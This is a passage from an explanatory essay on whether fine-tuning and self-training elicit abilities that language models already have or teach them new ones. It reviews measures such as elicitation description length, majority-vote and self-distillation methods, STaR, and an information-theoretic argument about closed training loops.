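With 100 facts and a saving of 2 bits per fact, EDL is about 0.18 bits per example after 20 examples, because the model still lacks most of the facts on the test. It peaks at 0.6 bits per example after about 180 examples, then falls as the examples start to repeat known facts. Total EDL levels off at 200 bits. When training only elicits an ability the model already has, EDL per example falls from the start.

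#### Evidence and weaknesses

*Bits That Count* applies the measure to real models on tasks that include arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. Elicitation needed orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and in many cases a few bits in a single example were enough to reach much of a model's maximum score. The most persuasive evidence is an intervention that Donoway and colleagues summarise, because the experimenters knew that the skill was present. They first taught models a skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, and then measured how much information the models needed for a task that used it. The earlier training cut that amount by a factor of 10 to 100 and changed the curve from the teaching shape to the elicitation shape.

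The measure depends on the training procedure. If the learning rate is too low, the model's loss stays high for longer and Alice's message grows, so slow training on a latent ability can look like teaching. Comparisons are fair only when the procedure is held fixed. Donoway and colleagues also define EDL only for supervised fine-tuning and leave reinforcement learning to later work, although much of the dispute about reasoning models concerns reinforcement learning.

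Even a few bits of learned information can be entirely new to the model. Learning which of a thousand possible names belongs to a new employee takes about 10 bits, the same number needed to select a sub-model with a weight of one in a thousand. But the name answers only one question, while the sub-model may improve answers to thousands. EDL averages over the test questions, so a rule that saves Δ bits on 1% of them adds only Δ/100 to the average improvement. A narrow skill taught from nothing can therefore add little to EDL.

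### How few parameters are enough

A simpler test is to count the parameters that have to change. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a 2025 paper, Donoway and others trained a small random selection of a model's parameters and froze the rest. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands, still a tiny share of a model with billions. Across several model families, sizes and kinds of task, recovery followed an S-shaped logistic curve as the number of trained parameters grew. Because the parameters were chosen at random, they are unlikely to be where the network stores the skill, and training them seems instead to bring out a skill stored elsewhere in the network.

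The 13-parameter adapter of Morris and colleagues holds 208 bits, at 16 bits per parameter. For a given starting model and adapter design, training can therefore produce at most 2²⁰⁸ different results. That allows for an enormous number of models, but 208 bits is only about as much information as 26 letters of plain text, too little to hold a course in school mathematics. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already stored the knowledge and only its style had to change, for instance towards longer written working.

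Training few parameters does limit how much a model can learn, but less than it may seem to. The 208 bits could hold about 20 entries of a lookup table, each chosen from a thousand words, and Gröger and colleagues' shift adapter did learn such tables. The change to the network can also be large, because the adapter acts on weight matrices throughout the model. It might even connect parts that had never worked together, as happened with colour and size in Park and colleagues' image generators.

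An ability isn't necessarily new just because it takes many parameters to bring out. Morris and colleagues found that, with the same starting model and the same kind of problem, supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than reinforcement learning did to reach the same performance. Whether the ability was already latent in the model can't depend on which method was used. They hypothesize that a written demonstration mixes the useful part with incidental wording, and supervised training has to fit all of it. The reward in reinforcement learning carries much less information, but all of it is about success. If that is right, the number of parameters needed depends partly on how much irrelevant detail the training signal contains.

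How much training a few parameters helps also depends heavily on the model. Llama models hardly improved when Morris and colleagues trained fewer than five parameters, but one reached 85% on GSM8K with 500. Qwen models needed roughly a tenth as many parameters as Llama models to perform equally well. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. That would still count as elicitation, but some of what training brought out would be memorized material rather than a general ability to reason.

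The share of the gain that comes from training only a few parameters also depends on the model's size. On the six mathematics tests, training 16 parameters of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 produced 29% of the gain from training all of them, while training 13 parameters of the 7-billion-parameter model produced 66%. All of these results are in mathematics.

Donoway and colleagues divide EDL by the number of trained parameters. In their experiments, small adapters began to fall behind full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter when training elicited an ability, and at 1 bit or more when it taught one. An elicited ability that takes 10 bits would then need 100 to 1,000 parameters, and a taught one that takes 10,000 bits would need up to about 10,000. They have no theory that explains these thresholds.

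### Whether the model could have got there without training

Both measures look at the training. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, look at the model before training and ask what it could already produce. They start from a standard result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If p₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is

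q(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β).

Training multiplies the probabilities of the model's existing answers, as examples in a prompt multiply the weights in a mixture. Suppose a model answers a question correctly once in 10,000 attempts, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.2, the odds of a correct answer rise 148-fold, but the success rate reaches only 1.5%. With β = 0.1, the odds rise 22,000-fold and the success rate reaches 69%. Someone who saw only the scores would think that a new ability had appeared, although training only reweighted answers the model could already give.

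Li and Liu separate elicitation from capability creation by what a model can practically reach. They define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can produce within a limited budget for sampling, search and training. Making a behaviour in this set more likely is elicitation, and enlarging the set is capability creation, which includes teaching. The definition needs a limited budget because a language model gives some probability to every possible string of tokens. The formula can't raise a probability of zero, but if any probability above zero counted as already having the ability, all training would be elicitation.

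Some behaviours in the set are common, and others appear only in large samples. Harder ones lie behind what Li and Liu call barriers, where the model must get through a series of unlikely steps to succeed. If a model gets each step of a ten-step proof right one time in ten, it produces a complete proof about once in ten billion attempts. If a checker can confirm each step and the model can keep the ones that pass, it needs only about a hundred attempts at single steps. Only the procedure around the network differs. Li and Liu class training that depends on this step-by-step checking as creation, because ordinary sampling would almost never have supplied the proof to learn from.

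This account usefully separates the question from the choice of training method. Reinforcement learning may only amplify abilities the model already had, while supervised fine-tuning on answers from a stronger model or from a search can extend a model's reach. But the classification depends on the sampling budget. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, 50 samples have a 5% chance of including a success, and 10,000 samples are almost certain to include one. The same training on the same model would therefore count as creation for an experimenter who draws 50 samples and as elicitation for one who draws 10,000. Li and Liu accept that reach is relative to the model, the sampling method, the means of evaluation and the budget, and that there is no single correct way to estimate it.

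Sampling can also overstate or understate a model's knowledge. On a four-choice test, a model that guesses at random will almost certainly pick the right option at least once in 50 attempts. *Inside-Out* (2025) compares the facts that models encode internally with the facts they express, and describes an extreme case in which a model has perfect internal knowledge of an answer but is very unlikely to generate it even once in repeated sampling. A measure that counts successes, such as pass@k, would miss that knowledge.

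### Half-remembered facts

Facts are a good test of these criteria because each one can be marked right or wrong on its own. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2026) used codes from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of medical signs and symptoms in which ataxia (poor coordination of movement) has the code HP:0001251. A model can't work out such a code by reasoning, so it must have seen the code to produce it.

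When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was asked for the codes of 800 terms and always chose its most likely token, it got 22 right (2.8%). The researchers then sampled 50 answers per term and called a fact latent if at least one was correct. Luck plays little part, because 50 random picks from the ontology's 18,961 codes would include the right one about 0.3% of the time. Finally, they fine-tuned the model with LoRA for 20 passes through all 800 term-code pairs.

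The latent facts took an average of 2.9 passes to learn, and the others took 11.4. By the end, the model had learned 98.4% of the latent facts and 69.7% of the rest. Latent facts that had appeared in at least 10% of the samples took one pass on average, compared with 3.4 for those that had appeared less often. Latent knowledge still predicted faster learning after Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi allowed for how often the terms and codes occur in the medical literature.

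So the criterion of reach predicts how easily a model learns a fact, but it does not divide facts into two kinds. A model that gave all 18,961 codes equal probability would need about 14 bits to learn the right one. If the right code already appears in 2% of its answers, it needs 5.6 bits, and at 10% it needs 3.3 bits. On this view, pretraining had taught part of the fact and fine-tuning supplied the rest, so calling the result elicitation or teaching requires choosing a cut-off. The cut-off of 50 samples is also imprecise. A code with a 1% chance of appearing in any sample would show up in only about 40% of such tests, so the model had probably partly learned some facts in the "absent" group too.

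A second experiment comes closer to pure elicitation. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi fine-tuned the same model on 400 codes from the Gene Ontology, which catalogues the functions of genes, and tested it on 400 others. The codes are arbitrary, so training on the first set can't have taught the model the second. Yet of the 379 held-out codes that the model got wrong at first, it got 22 right at some point during training. Most of these were among the roughly 40 that had shown signs of latent knowledge, while results on the codes without such signs hardly changed.

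Of the 43 Gene Ontology codes that the model knew at the start, 24 became wrong at some point during training, and the loss was worse for codes outside the training set. If two codes are almost tied for first place, nearly any change to the weights can swap them, which can turn a wrong answer right or a right one wrong. Fine-tuning on related facts may have helped the model recall codes in general, or it may only have caused such swaps. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and it used only one set of training settings.

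### Training on labels the model finds coherent

If no correct answers enter the training at all, any improvement ought to be elicitation. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, came close to this with a method called internal coherence maximization (ICM). It starts from a base model and a pile of unlabelled questions, such as whether a proposed solution to a mathematics problem is correct. It looks for a set of labels with a high value of

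U = α Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions).

The first term, weighted by α, rewards labels that the model can predict from one another, which should happen when they all follow one concept that the model recognises. The second term penalises simple contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one problem as true. Without it, the search can end up giving every example the same label, which makes the labels easy to predict but useless.

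The search begins with about eight random labels. It repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label that is most probable under the model given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if U rises. It occasionally keeps a change that lowers U, but less often as the search goes on. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned the base model on the final labels. The table compares the resulting accuracy with that of the same models trained on labels from other sources.

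| Task | Reference labels | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution correct? (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this claim true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

The reference labels are the benchmark's correct answers, except on Alpaca, where they come from one human annotator per example. On the first three tasks, the base models often did no better than guessing when asked directly. On the fourth, human annotators got only 60% right. Wen and colleagues found the results suspiciously good, so they reran the search on files with the answers removed, and one of them reproduced the findings on a different model with separate code. When they randomly corrupted correct labels to match the accuracy of ICM's labels,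 the models did worse with them than with ICM's, perhaps because ICM's errors fit the way the model already understands the task.

This is strong evidence that the models had concepts such as truth and mathematical correctness before anyone trained them on these tasks. However, the method is not entirely self-contained, because people supply the rule about contradictions. Without that rule, the search on Alpaca almost always gave every example the same label, so success there depended on a tiny amount of outside information.

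The EDL of ICM's fine-tuning step would be a positive number of bits, because the base model predicts the labels badly at first, even though Alice would not need to send Bob any labels. Bob has the same model and the same questions, so he could run the search himself. EDL measures how much the model's immediate predictions have improved, and here the improvement came from computation on what the model already contained.

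To find a limit of ICM, Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers poems that mention the sun. They built pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun", and told the model only to judge which was better. ICM did no better than guessing. A 70-billion-parameter model can presumably detect the word "sun", but nothing in the task connected that word with quality. ICM searches for coherent labels, so it would find whatever the model associates with a good poem. Wen and colleagues conclude that their method can elicit only concepts already salient to the model.

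*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason. It treats the pretrained model as a prior, under which the most coherent set of answers is also the one with the shortest description. It proves that this kind of self-improvement succeeds when the prior is a good approximation to the process that generated the data. A private preference for poems about the sun is not part of that prior in any useful way, so the model cannot learn it without outside labels, though it may not need many. If a thousand rules for preferring one poem to another are equally plausible under the prior, correct labels for as few as ten well-chosen pairs could identify the rule about the sun.

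## How a model is trained on its own selected answers

According to the third premise, sampling, filtering and fine-tuning raise the weight of the best sub-model. Researchers have built several training methods on this idea, which differ mainly in how they pick the answers to train on. A developer can train a model on everything it writes, its most frequent answers, the answers it rates as most probable, or only the answers that a checker accepts. The more the choice depends on something outside the model, the weaker the evidence that the gain came from the model itself.

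### The translation experiment

Gwern's main example of a gain without new information was the small GPT-3 that learned from a larger one's French translations. In the reply to harsimony, Gwern called this "a completely closed circle". The description fits an OpenAI experiment that Han, Babuschkin and colleagues (2021) reported in *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation with Generative Language Models Only*. It had five steps:

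1. The full GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, translates 1,024 sentences in each direction between English and French, with no examples in its prompt.
2. A smaller model gets three of these translations as examples in each prompt and translates four million sentences in each direction.
3. The researchers drop the examples and fine-tune the smaller model to give the same translations without them.
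4. They reverse every pair, so that the model learns to produce the original human sentence from its own translation of it. This is called backtranslation.
5. They repeat the backtranslation for 40 rounds, with a million new translations in each direction per round.

The smaller models had between 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The table gives their English-to-French scores in BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely a translation matches a human one. In the two right-hand columns, the full GPT-3 wrote the translations in step 2.

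| Stage | 125M, own translations | 1.3B, own translations | 125M, GPT-3's translations | 1.3B, GPT-3's translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt, no training | 1.2 | 14.3 | 1.2 | 14.3 |
| After step 3 | 0.6 | 22.2 | 34.1 | 37.1 |
| After step 4 | 7.9 | 34.7 | 34.7 | 39.1 |
| After step 5 | 30.5 | 39.1 | 35.6 | 39.8 |

Only step 3, which used the model's own translations, comes close to a closed loop, because the model itself wrote all the French it learned to produce. This step raised the 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 14.3 to 22.2. The model then translated better without examples than it had with them, as Gwern's account predicts. GPT-3 supplied the examples in the prompts, but they seem to have mattered little. When Han and colleagues gave a 760-million-parameter model only three human translations, it finished with about the same score as with 2,048.

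The other 17 points came from backtranslation, which isn't closed because its targets are sentences that people wrote. They come from a stock of about 20 million in each language, and a model can learn the gender of a French noun from them. Extra text from the web raised the best model's score further, to 42.1. The score rose so quickly in step 4 that Han and colleagues thought the models already knew French and were "merely misaligned". But by the end of that step the model had also trained on four million French sentences written by people.

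The 125-million-parameter model fits Gwern's account worst, although it is the clearest case of a small model learning from a large one. Training on its own translations did not help, while training on translations from GPT-3, which has 1,400 times as many parameters, raised its score to 34.1. Gwern argued that sample translations contain very little information about French, but at 25 words a sentence, four million translations come to about 100 million words. The small model may already have had some of the ability, but the experiment shows no sign of it before the training on GPT-3's translations.

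The teacher's score is better evidence of selection. GPT-3 scored only 30.0 when it used its own translations as examples, so the student did better than the model it copied. Perhaps GPT-3's translations were mostly good but occasionally bad, and the student learned what most of them had in common. Han and colleagues also discarded pairs in which one sentence was more than twice as long as the other, which would have removed some of the bad translations.

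### Training on raw samples

If a model trains on its own answers exactly as it samples them, with no selection at all, the average effect is zero. Training on an answer y moves the weights in the direction that raises log p(y). Averaged over the model's own answers, the movement is

Σ_y p(y) ∇log p(y) = ∇ Σ_y p(y) = ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are. A single batch of samples will still push the model somewhere, but only at random. This bears out harsimony's low expectations of a loop with no filter.

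The result no longer holds if the sampling differs even slightly from the model's own probabilities. A team at Apple, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), exploited this in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*. Their method works as follows:

1. Collect about 10,000 competition programming problems, without solutions.
2. Sample one answer to each problem at a chosen temperature. At every position, rule out all but the most probable tokens, which is called truncation.
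3. Throw away empty answers and one-line stubs, and keep everything else, right or wrong.
4. Fine-tune the starting model on these answers.
5. Use the new model with its own settings for temperature and truncation.

On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of recent programming problems, this raised the share of problems that Qwen3-30B-Instruct solved at the first attempt from 42.4% to 55.3%, and from 18.3% to 33.6% on the hard problems. The five other models that Zhang and colleagues tried also improved, by 2.1 to 7.5 points. The model that improved least had already been trained by its developers to reason at length.

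Their explanation distinguishes two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", only one token is right, but many wrong ones share a little of the probability. At a "fork", several tokens are reasonable, such as the openings of a loop and of a recursive call, and they lead to different solutions. A low temperature prevents slips at the locks but makes the model choose the same branch at nearly every fork. A high temperature lets it try other branches but causes more slips. Even a small chance of a slip matters because a program has many locks. If a program has 1,000 locks and the model gets each right with probability 99.9%, only 37% of its programs contain no slip. Raising that probability to 99.99% raises the share to 90%.

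Training on truncated samples lowers the probability of every token the truncation ruled out. At a lock, this removes most of the wrong tokens. At a fork, the good options remain after truncation, and the raised temperature evens out their probabilities. The trained model can then run at a higher temperature without breaking its programs. Zhang and colleagues found that their trained 30-billion-parameter model assigned less probability to unlikely tokens than the starting model did, and that raising the temperature had more effect on its choice among the likely ones. Its success rate within five attempts rose from 53.5% to 71.6%, a larger gain than for a single attempt.

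None of the settings tested on the starting model gave the same result. Across a range of temperatures, the model's score stayed between 41.3% and 43.5%. The same temperature applies to the whole program, so a change that helps at the forks hurts at the locks.

More surprisingly, the model improved even when the samples it trained on were mostly useless. Zhang and colleagues raised the sampling temperature to 2 and turned truncation off, after which about 62% of the answers contained no usable code and many ended in a jumble of languages. Training on them still raised the score to 48.1%, the best result from a grid of checkpoints and temperatures, though neighbouring settings came within a point or two.

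That gain is very unlikely to have come from correct programs, but locks and forks do not fully explain it either. Zhang and colleagues' theory implies that a model that fitted these untruncated samples perfectly would be the same as the starting model at twice the temperature, which a user could undo with the temperature setting. Yet the trained model beat every setting they tried on the starting model. The gain probably depends on what the network learns before it fits the samples perfectly, which the theory does not cover.

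Self-distillation is good evidence that the starting model could already write better programs, because the training included almost no information about correct programs. It is weaker evidence that the model contained a dormant sub-model that training activated. The method seems to make small corrections at thousands of positions, and the model may reach better solutions simply because it makes fewer errors that ruin them.

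### Majority vote

A vote among the model's own answers gives a more direct signal. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, applied it to PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from Google:

1. Give the model a few worked examples and sample 32 answers to each question, each with written reasoning.
2. Find the most common final answer.
3. Keep every piece of reasoning that ended in that answer.
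4. Rewrite each one in four formats, with and without examples in the prompt and with and without the reasoning.
5. Fine-tune the model on the result.

The training does not use the benchmarks' correct answers. Gwern had predicted that the trained model's single answers would match the starting model's vote. The table compares the two on test questions that the model did not train on.

| Test | Single answer before | Vote before | Single answer after |
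|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 56.5% | 74.4% | 73.5% |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 70.6% | 78.2% | 76.2% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 85.2% | 88.7% | 88.3% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 86.4% | 90.0% | 93.0% |
| ANLI-A2 (does one sentence follow from another?) | 58.9% | 64.5% | 65.3% |
| ANLI-A3 (the same, harder) | 60.6% | 63.4% | 67.3% |

The prediction holds closely on the first three tests. On the other three, single answers after training scored higher than the vote before training. On all six, a vote after training did better still, reaching 82.1% on GSM8K. The training also strengthened something more general than the model's answers to particular questions. After training on questions from all six sets together, the model improved on six sets that it had not trained on, for example from 35.8% to 39.0% on algebra word problems.

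Including the reasoning in the training data mattered a great deal. When Huang, Gu and colleagues trained the model on the answers alone, its GSM8K score rose to just 61.6%. When they had the model write its own questions, starting from ten real ones, the score still reached 66.2%. That version is closer to a closed loop, although people wrote the ten questions and the worked examples.

#### When the vote is wrong

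Suppose the model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and six different wrong answers 10% of the time each. A single attempt will usually be wrong, but a vote among 32 attempts will almost always pick the right answer, and after training on that answer the model will usually give it. If instead one wrong answer comes up 40% of the time, the right one 30%, and three other wrong answers 10% each, the vote will usually pick the most common wrong answer, and training will make the model give it more often.

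More attempts do not help in the second case, where the model's most common answer is wrong. The right answer wins about one vote in four by luck with 32 attempts, but almost never with 1,000. If every vote uses enough attempts to remove the luck, the share of correct training labels equals the share of questions whose most common answer is right.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, put this into a formula for questions with two possible answers. Let B be 1 if the model's more common answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let V be the chance that a vote among m samples misses the more common answer. The chance that the vote is wrong is

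U = (1 − B)V + B(1 − V).

V shrinks quickly as the number of samples, m, grows. If one answer has a share of 1/2 + γ, V is at most exp(−2mγ²). For a share of 70% and 65 samples, this bound is about 0.6%, so the vote picks that answer more than 99% of the time, whether it is right or wrong.

The model can't use the votes alone to tell these two cases apart, because both look equally decisive. Wang and colleagues conclude that correcting a wrong majority generally takes outside supervision, and their method only makes training more cautious where the vote is close. That caution is useful on average. Huang, Gu and colleagues found that on the GSM8K training questions, winning answers with a larger share of the vote were more often right. Questions that invite a common misconception will be exceptions, and *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns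 that such exceptions are most likely in complex reasoning.

#### Passing the starting model's vote

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used the vote as a reward in reinforcement learning. For each question, the model writes 64 answers, and the most common one becomes the provisional label. An answer earns 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. The model trains on 32 of the answers and then votes again, so the labels change as the model changes. The training questions are the test questions, without the correct answers.

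The method, test-time reinforcement learning, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. The same model rose from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a broader test, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on graduate-level science questions. Results also varied between models, with Mistral-Nemo falling from 0.8% to zero on AIME. Some of the largest gains may come partly from formatting, since the vote counts only answers that a program can extract.

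Zuo and colleagues treat the accuracy of the starting model's vote as the traditional limit of this kind of training and report that their models exceeded it. In a run on another set of competition problems, single answers and votes improved together. They take this as evidence that a model can keep improving itself, but it is also compatible with Gwern's account, because the limit applies to each question separately and a sub-model works across many questions.

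In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, the best sub-model has a weight of 30% and is always right. On 80 of the questions, the wrong answers are split among many alternatives, so the right answer wins the vote. On the other 20, a single wrong answer gets 40% and wins. Training on the 80 correct labels raises the best sub-model's weight, and some of that increase carries over to the other 20 questions. If its weight there passes that of the wrong answer, the vote changes and the model gets more questions right than its starting vote did. This improvement requires no new information about the task. The outcome depends on whether the 20 wrong labels push the model in one direction, as a shared misconception would, or in many directions that partly cancel.

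When the errors do reinforce one another, training makes the model more likely to repeat them. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* describes a case from 2026 in which a popular wrong answer earns the reward and gains a larger share of the vote each round. The paper's remedy is to check answers with an outside tool, so that the reward no longer depends on the model's votes alone.

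### The model's own score

Voting requires answers that can match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice options. Two good stories won't match, but a model can still score them, for instance by the probability it assigns to each. In December 2024, Huang, Block and colleagues built a general theory on such scores in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. In the process they call sharpening, training shifts a model's probability towards the answers it already scores highest.

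A model can gain from its own ratings because ordinary sampling does not find the answer with the highest rating. Suppose a model starts an answer with token A 60% of the time and token B 40% of the time. Three continuations are equally likely after A, but one continuation has a 90% probability after B. The most probable complete answer therefore starts with B and has a probability of 36%, compared with 20% for each answer starting with A. A model that always takes the most likely next token will start with A and miss the more probable answer.

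Finding the most probable answer becomes very hard when answers are long, although computing the probability of an answer that is already written is easy. Huang, Block and colleagues show that the search is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that always works. Sharpening does this search during training so that the model can produce the result directly afterwards.

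The formal definition uses y\*(x), the answer to prompt x with the highest probability under the starting model. A trained model q is (ε, δ)-sharpened if

P_x[ q(y\*(x) | x) ≥ 1 − δ ] ≥ 1 − ε.

The trained model gives the starting model's top-ranked answer with probability at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of prompts. Once that probability exceeds one half, always choosing the most likely next token produces that answer.

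The simplest way to sharpen a model is best-of-N followed by fine-tuning:

1. Sample N answers to each prompt from the starting model.
2. Add up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each answer.
3. Keep the answer with the highest total.
4. Fine-tune the model on the answers kept.

Reinforcement learning can do the same job. The reward is log p₀(y|x), the log-probability under the starting model. With this reward, Li and Liu's formula for training with a penalty of strength β becomes

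q(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x)^(1 + 1/β).

If two answers start at 30% and 20%, the first is 1.5 times as likely as the second. With β = 1 the ratio becomes 1.5², or 2.25, and with β = 0.1 it becomes 1.5¹¹, or about 86. Sharpening never changes the ranking, so if the starting model gives a wrong answer the highest probability, sharpening makes that answer even more likely.

#### Why coverage matters

Best-of-N can only keep an answer that has turned up among the samples. Huang, Block and colleagues measure how demanding this is by a coverage coefficient,

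C = E_x[ 1 / p₀(y\*(x) | x) ],

the average over prompts of one divided by the favourite answer's probability. A high C therefore means poor coverage. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and reads off their probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to C. Best-of-N with fine-tuning comes close to this minimum. If the favourite answer has a probability of one in a thousand on every prompt, C is 1,000, and about 3,000 samples per prompt are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it.

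Reinforcement learning can sometimes avoid the requirement by deliberately exploring answers that the starting model rarely gives. Huang, Block and colleagues prove this for models with a suitable structure, such as simple linear ones, where a few samples are enough to estimate the scores of unseen answers. The proof does not show whether large language models have enough of this structure.

#### Tests of sharpening

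Sharpening is useful only if the answers a model rates highly tend to be correct. Huang, Block and colleagues tested this on seven models and six tasks, including school mathematics, logic puzzles and college science. They drew up to 50 answers per question and picked the most probable one. This beat a single random sample for every combination of model and task. Compared with the tougher baseline of always choosing the most likely next token, every model improved on at least one task and every task improved for at least one model, but some combinations got worse.

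They found two reasons for the failures. When a model was poor at a task, its ratings contained little useful information. The total log-probability also favours short answers, because every additional token lowers it. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 ended up with answers that left out the reasoning it needed. Dividing the total by the answer's length generally gave larger gains, and so did majority voting. Majority voting fits the same theory if an answer's score is the combined probability of all the responses that reach it. In most cases, accuracy stopped rising after 10 or 20 samples.

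The training experiments used four promising combinations, with N set to 50. The improvements below are relative to the starting model's accuracy when it always picks the most likely next token.

| Model and task | Relative improvement after training |
|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini, MATH | 19.2% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini, ProntoQA (logic) | 12.5% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 8.9% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini, GSM8K | 1.8% |

The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because they come from the best checkpoint of each run, and picking that checkpoint requires knowing the correct answers. The Mistral figure is also uncertain by more than five percentage points. Still, the experiments show that a model trained on answers selected from 50 samples can then produce better answers in a single attempt. A large gap remains, because nearly every model answered most questions correctly at least once in 50 samples, but its own score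 often failed to pick out the correct answer. On true-or-false questions, however, guessing 50 times would also produce the correct answer at least once.

### A checker

A checker can pick out a correct answer even if the model rarely gives it and rates it poorly. In the earlier example, where a wrong answer had a 40% probability and the right one 30%, the checker keeps only the right answer, so training makes the model more likely to give it.

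Training on checked reasoning goes back to Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), who introduced the Self-Taught Reasoner in *STaR*. At the time, developers who wanted a model to reason in writing could train it on a large set of written solutions, which was expensive to collect by hand. They could also put a few worked examples in the prompt, but this was usually less accurate than fine-tuning a model to give answers directly. Many datasets already had correct final answers, however, and STaR uses those as the checker:

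1. Show the model about ten worked examples, and have it write out its reasoning and an answer for each training problem.
2. Keep the reasoning whenever the final answer is correct.
3. For each problem the model got wrong, add the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and ask for reasoning that leads to it. Keep the successful attempts, but delete the hint.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on everything kept.
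5. Use the new model to write the next set of solutions, and continue until the score stops rising.

Without the hints, STaR is a simple form of reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Zelikman and colleagues applied it to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge with five options per question, GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples in the prompt, 60.0% when fine-tuned to answer without reasoning, and 72.5% when trained with STaR. A fine-tuned GPT-3 about 30 times larger scored only slightly higher, at 73.0%, which is the kind of result Gwern had warned about.

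On GSM8K, the same method raised GPT-J's accuracy from 3.1% to only 10.7%. The model trained on 28.7% of the training problems because it never produced a correct solution to the rest. Hints accounted for only 0.5% of the problems. This coverage requirement affects every method that trains on correct samples. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not get started even on addition because it produced too little correct working.

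#### Hints and lucky guesses

Hints also let the model work backwards from the answer to reasoning that it might almost never write when working forwards. Training on this reasoning then makes the model more likely to write it without help. GPT-J's accuracy at adding two-digit numbers rose from less than 1% to 32% after one round with hints. With hints, it learned to add numbers of several lengths at once, whereas without them it could hardly add numbers of a given length until it was good at numbers one digit shorter. After 16 rounds with hints, it got 89.5% of all the additions right.

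Whether this counts as elicitation under Li and Liu's definition depends on how many samples an experimenter would have been willing to draw without hints. The hints contain the correct answers, so outside information enters the loop through both the prompt and the filter.

Checking only the final answer can also let bad reasoning through. Suppose a model reasons properly on 30% of five-choice questions and guesses on the rest. It will guess correctly on another 14%, so nearly a third of the reasoning that passes the check will come from lucky guesses. With two choices, the share would be more than half. Zelikman and colleagues identify tasks where guessing often succeeds as a weakness of the method.

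Sampling more attempts at a higher temperature does not solve this. Zelikman and colleagues tried it as a replacement for hints and got worse models, because more of the correct answers came from faulty reasoning. On arithmetic addition problems, the written steps eventually became meaningless. An ideal checker would examine the reasoning as well as the answer, but they left its design as an open problem.

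## Where new information can come from

Gwern's fourth premise is that sampling, filtering and fine-tuning add no information about the task when every signal comes from the model itself. This covers closed loops such as the majority vote, but not STaR, which used answer keys, or the translation experiment, which used human sentences. A theorem of information theory appears to prove the premise.

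### The data-processing inequality

The mutual information I(X;Y) is the average number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. Write X → Y → Z when Z depends on X only through Y, as a photocopy depends on a letter only through the scan. The data-processing inequality then says:

if X → Y → Z, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

The proof takes one line. The information that Y and Z together give about X can be split in two ways:

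I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z).

The second term on the left is zero because Z gives no further information about X once Y is known. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(X;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Y).

Gwern gave the gender of French nouns as an example of a limit. Let X be the gender of a noun, Y the pretrained model, and Z the same model after any number of rounds of training on its own answers. These rounds depend on X only through Y. They also use random numbers for sampling, but these are unrelated to French.

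Suppose the training text gives no evidence about the genders of 1,000 nouns, so any method of guessing gets about 500 right. If the model favors one gender for each noun with 55% probability, a majority vote over enough samples will almost always pick that gender, and training on the result will make the model give it 99% of the time. The model still gets about 500 right, but it is now confidently wrong about the rest, so its average loss on the correct gender rises from about 1 bit to 3.3 bits.

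The loop does help when the training text contains a hint. Suppose the spelling of each noun makes one gender 70% likely, and the model's probabilities reflect this. A single sampled answer is right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), because the model sometimes samples the less likely gender. After training on the majority vote, the model always gives the likelier gender and is right 70% of the time. As with the one-time gain Gwern describes, more rounds change nothing, because the hint provides only 0.12 bits of information per noun and the model already uses all of it.

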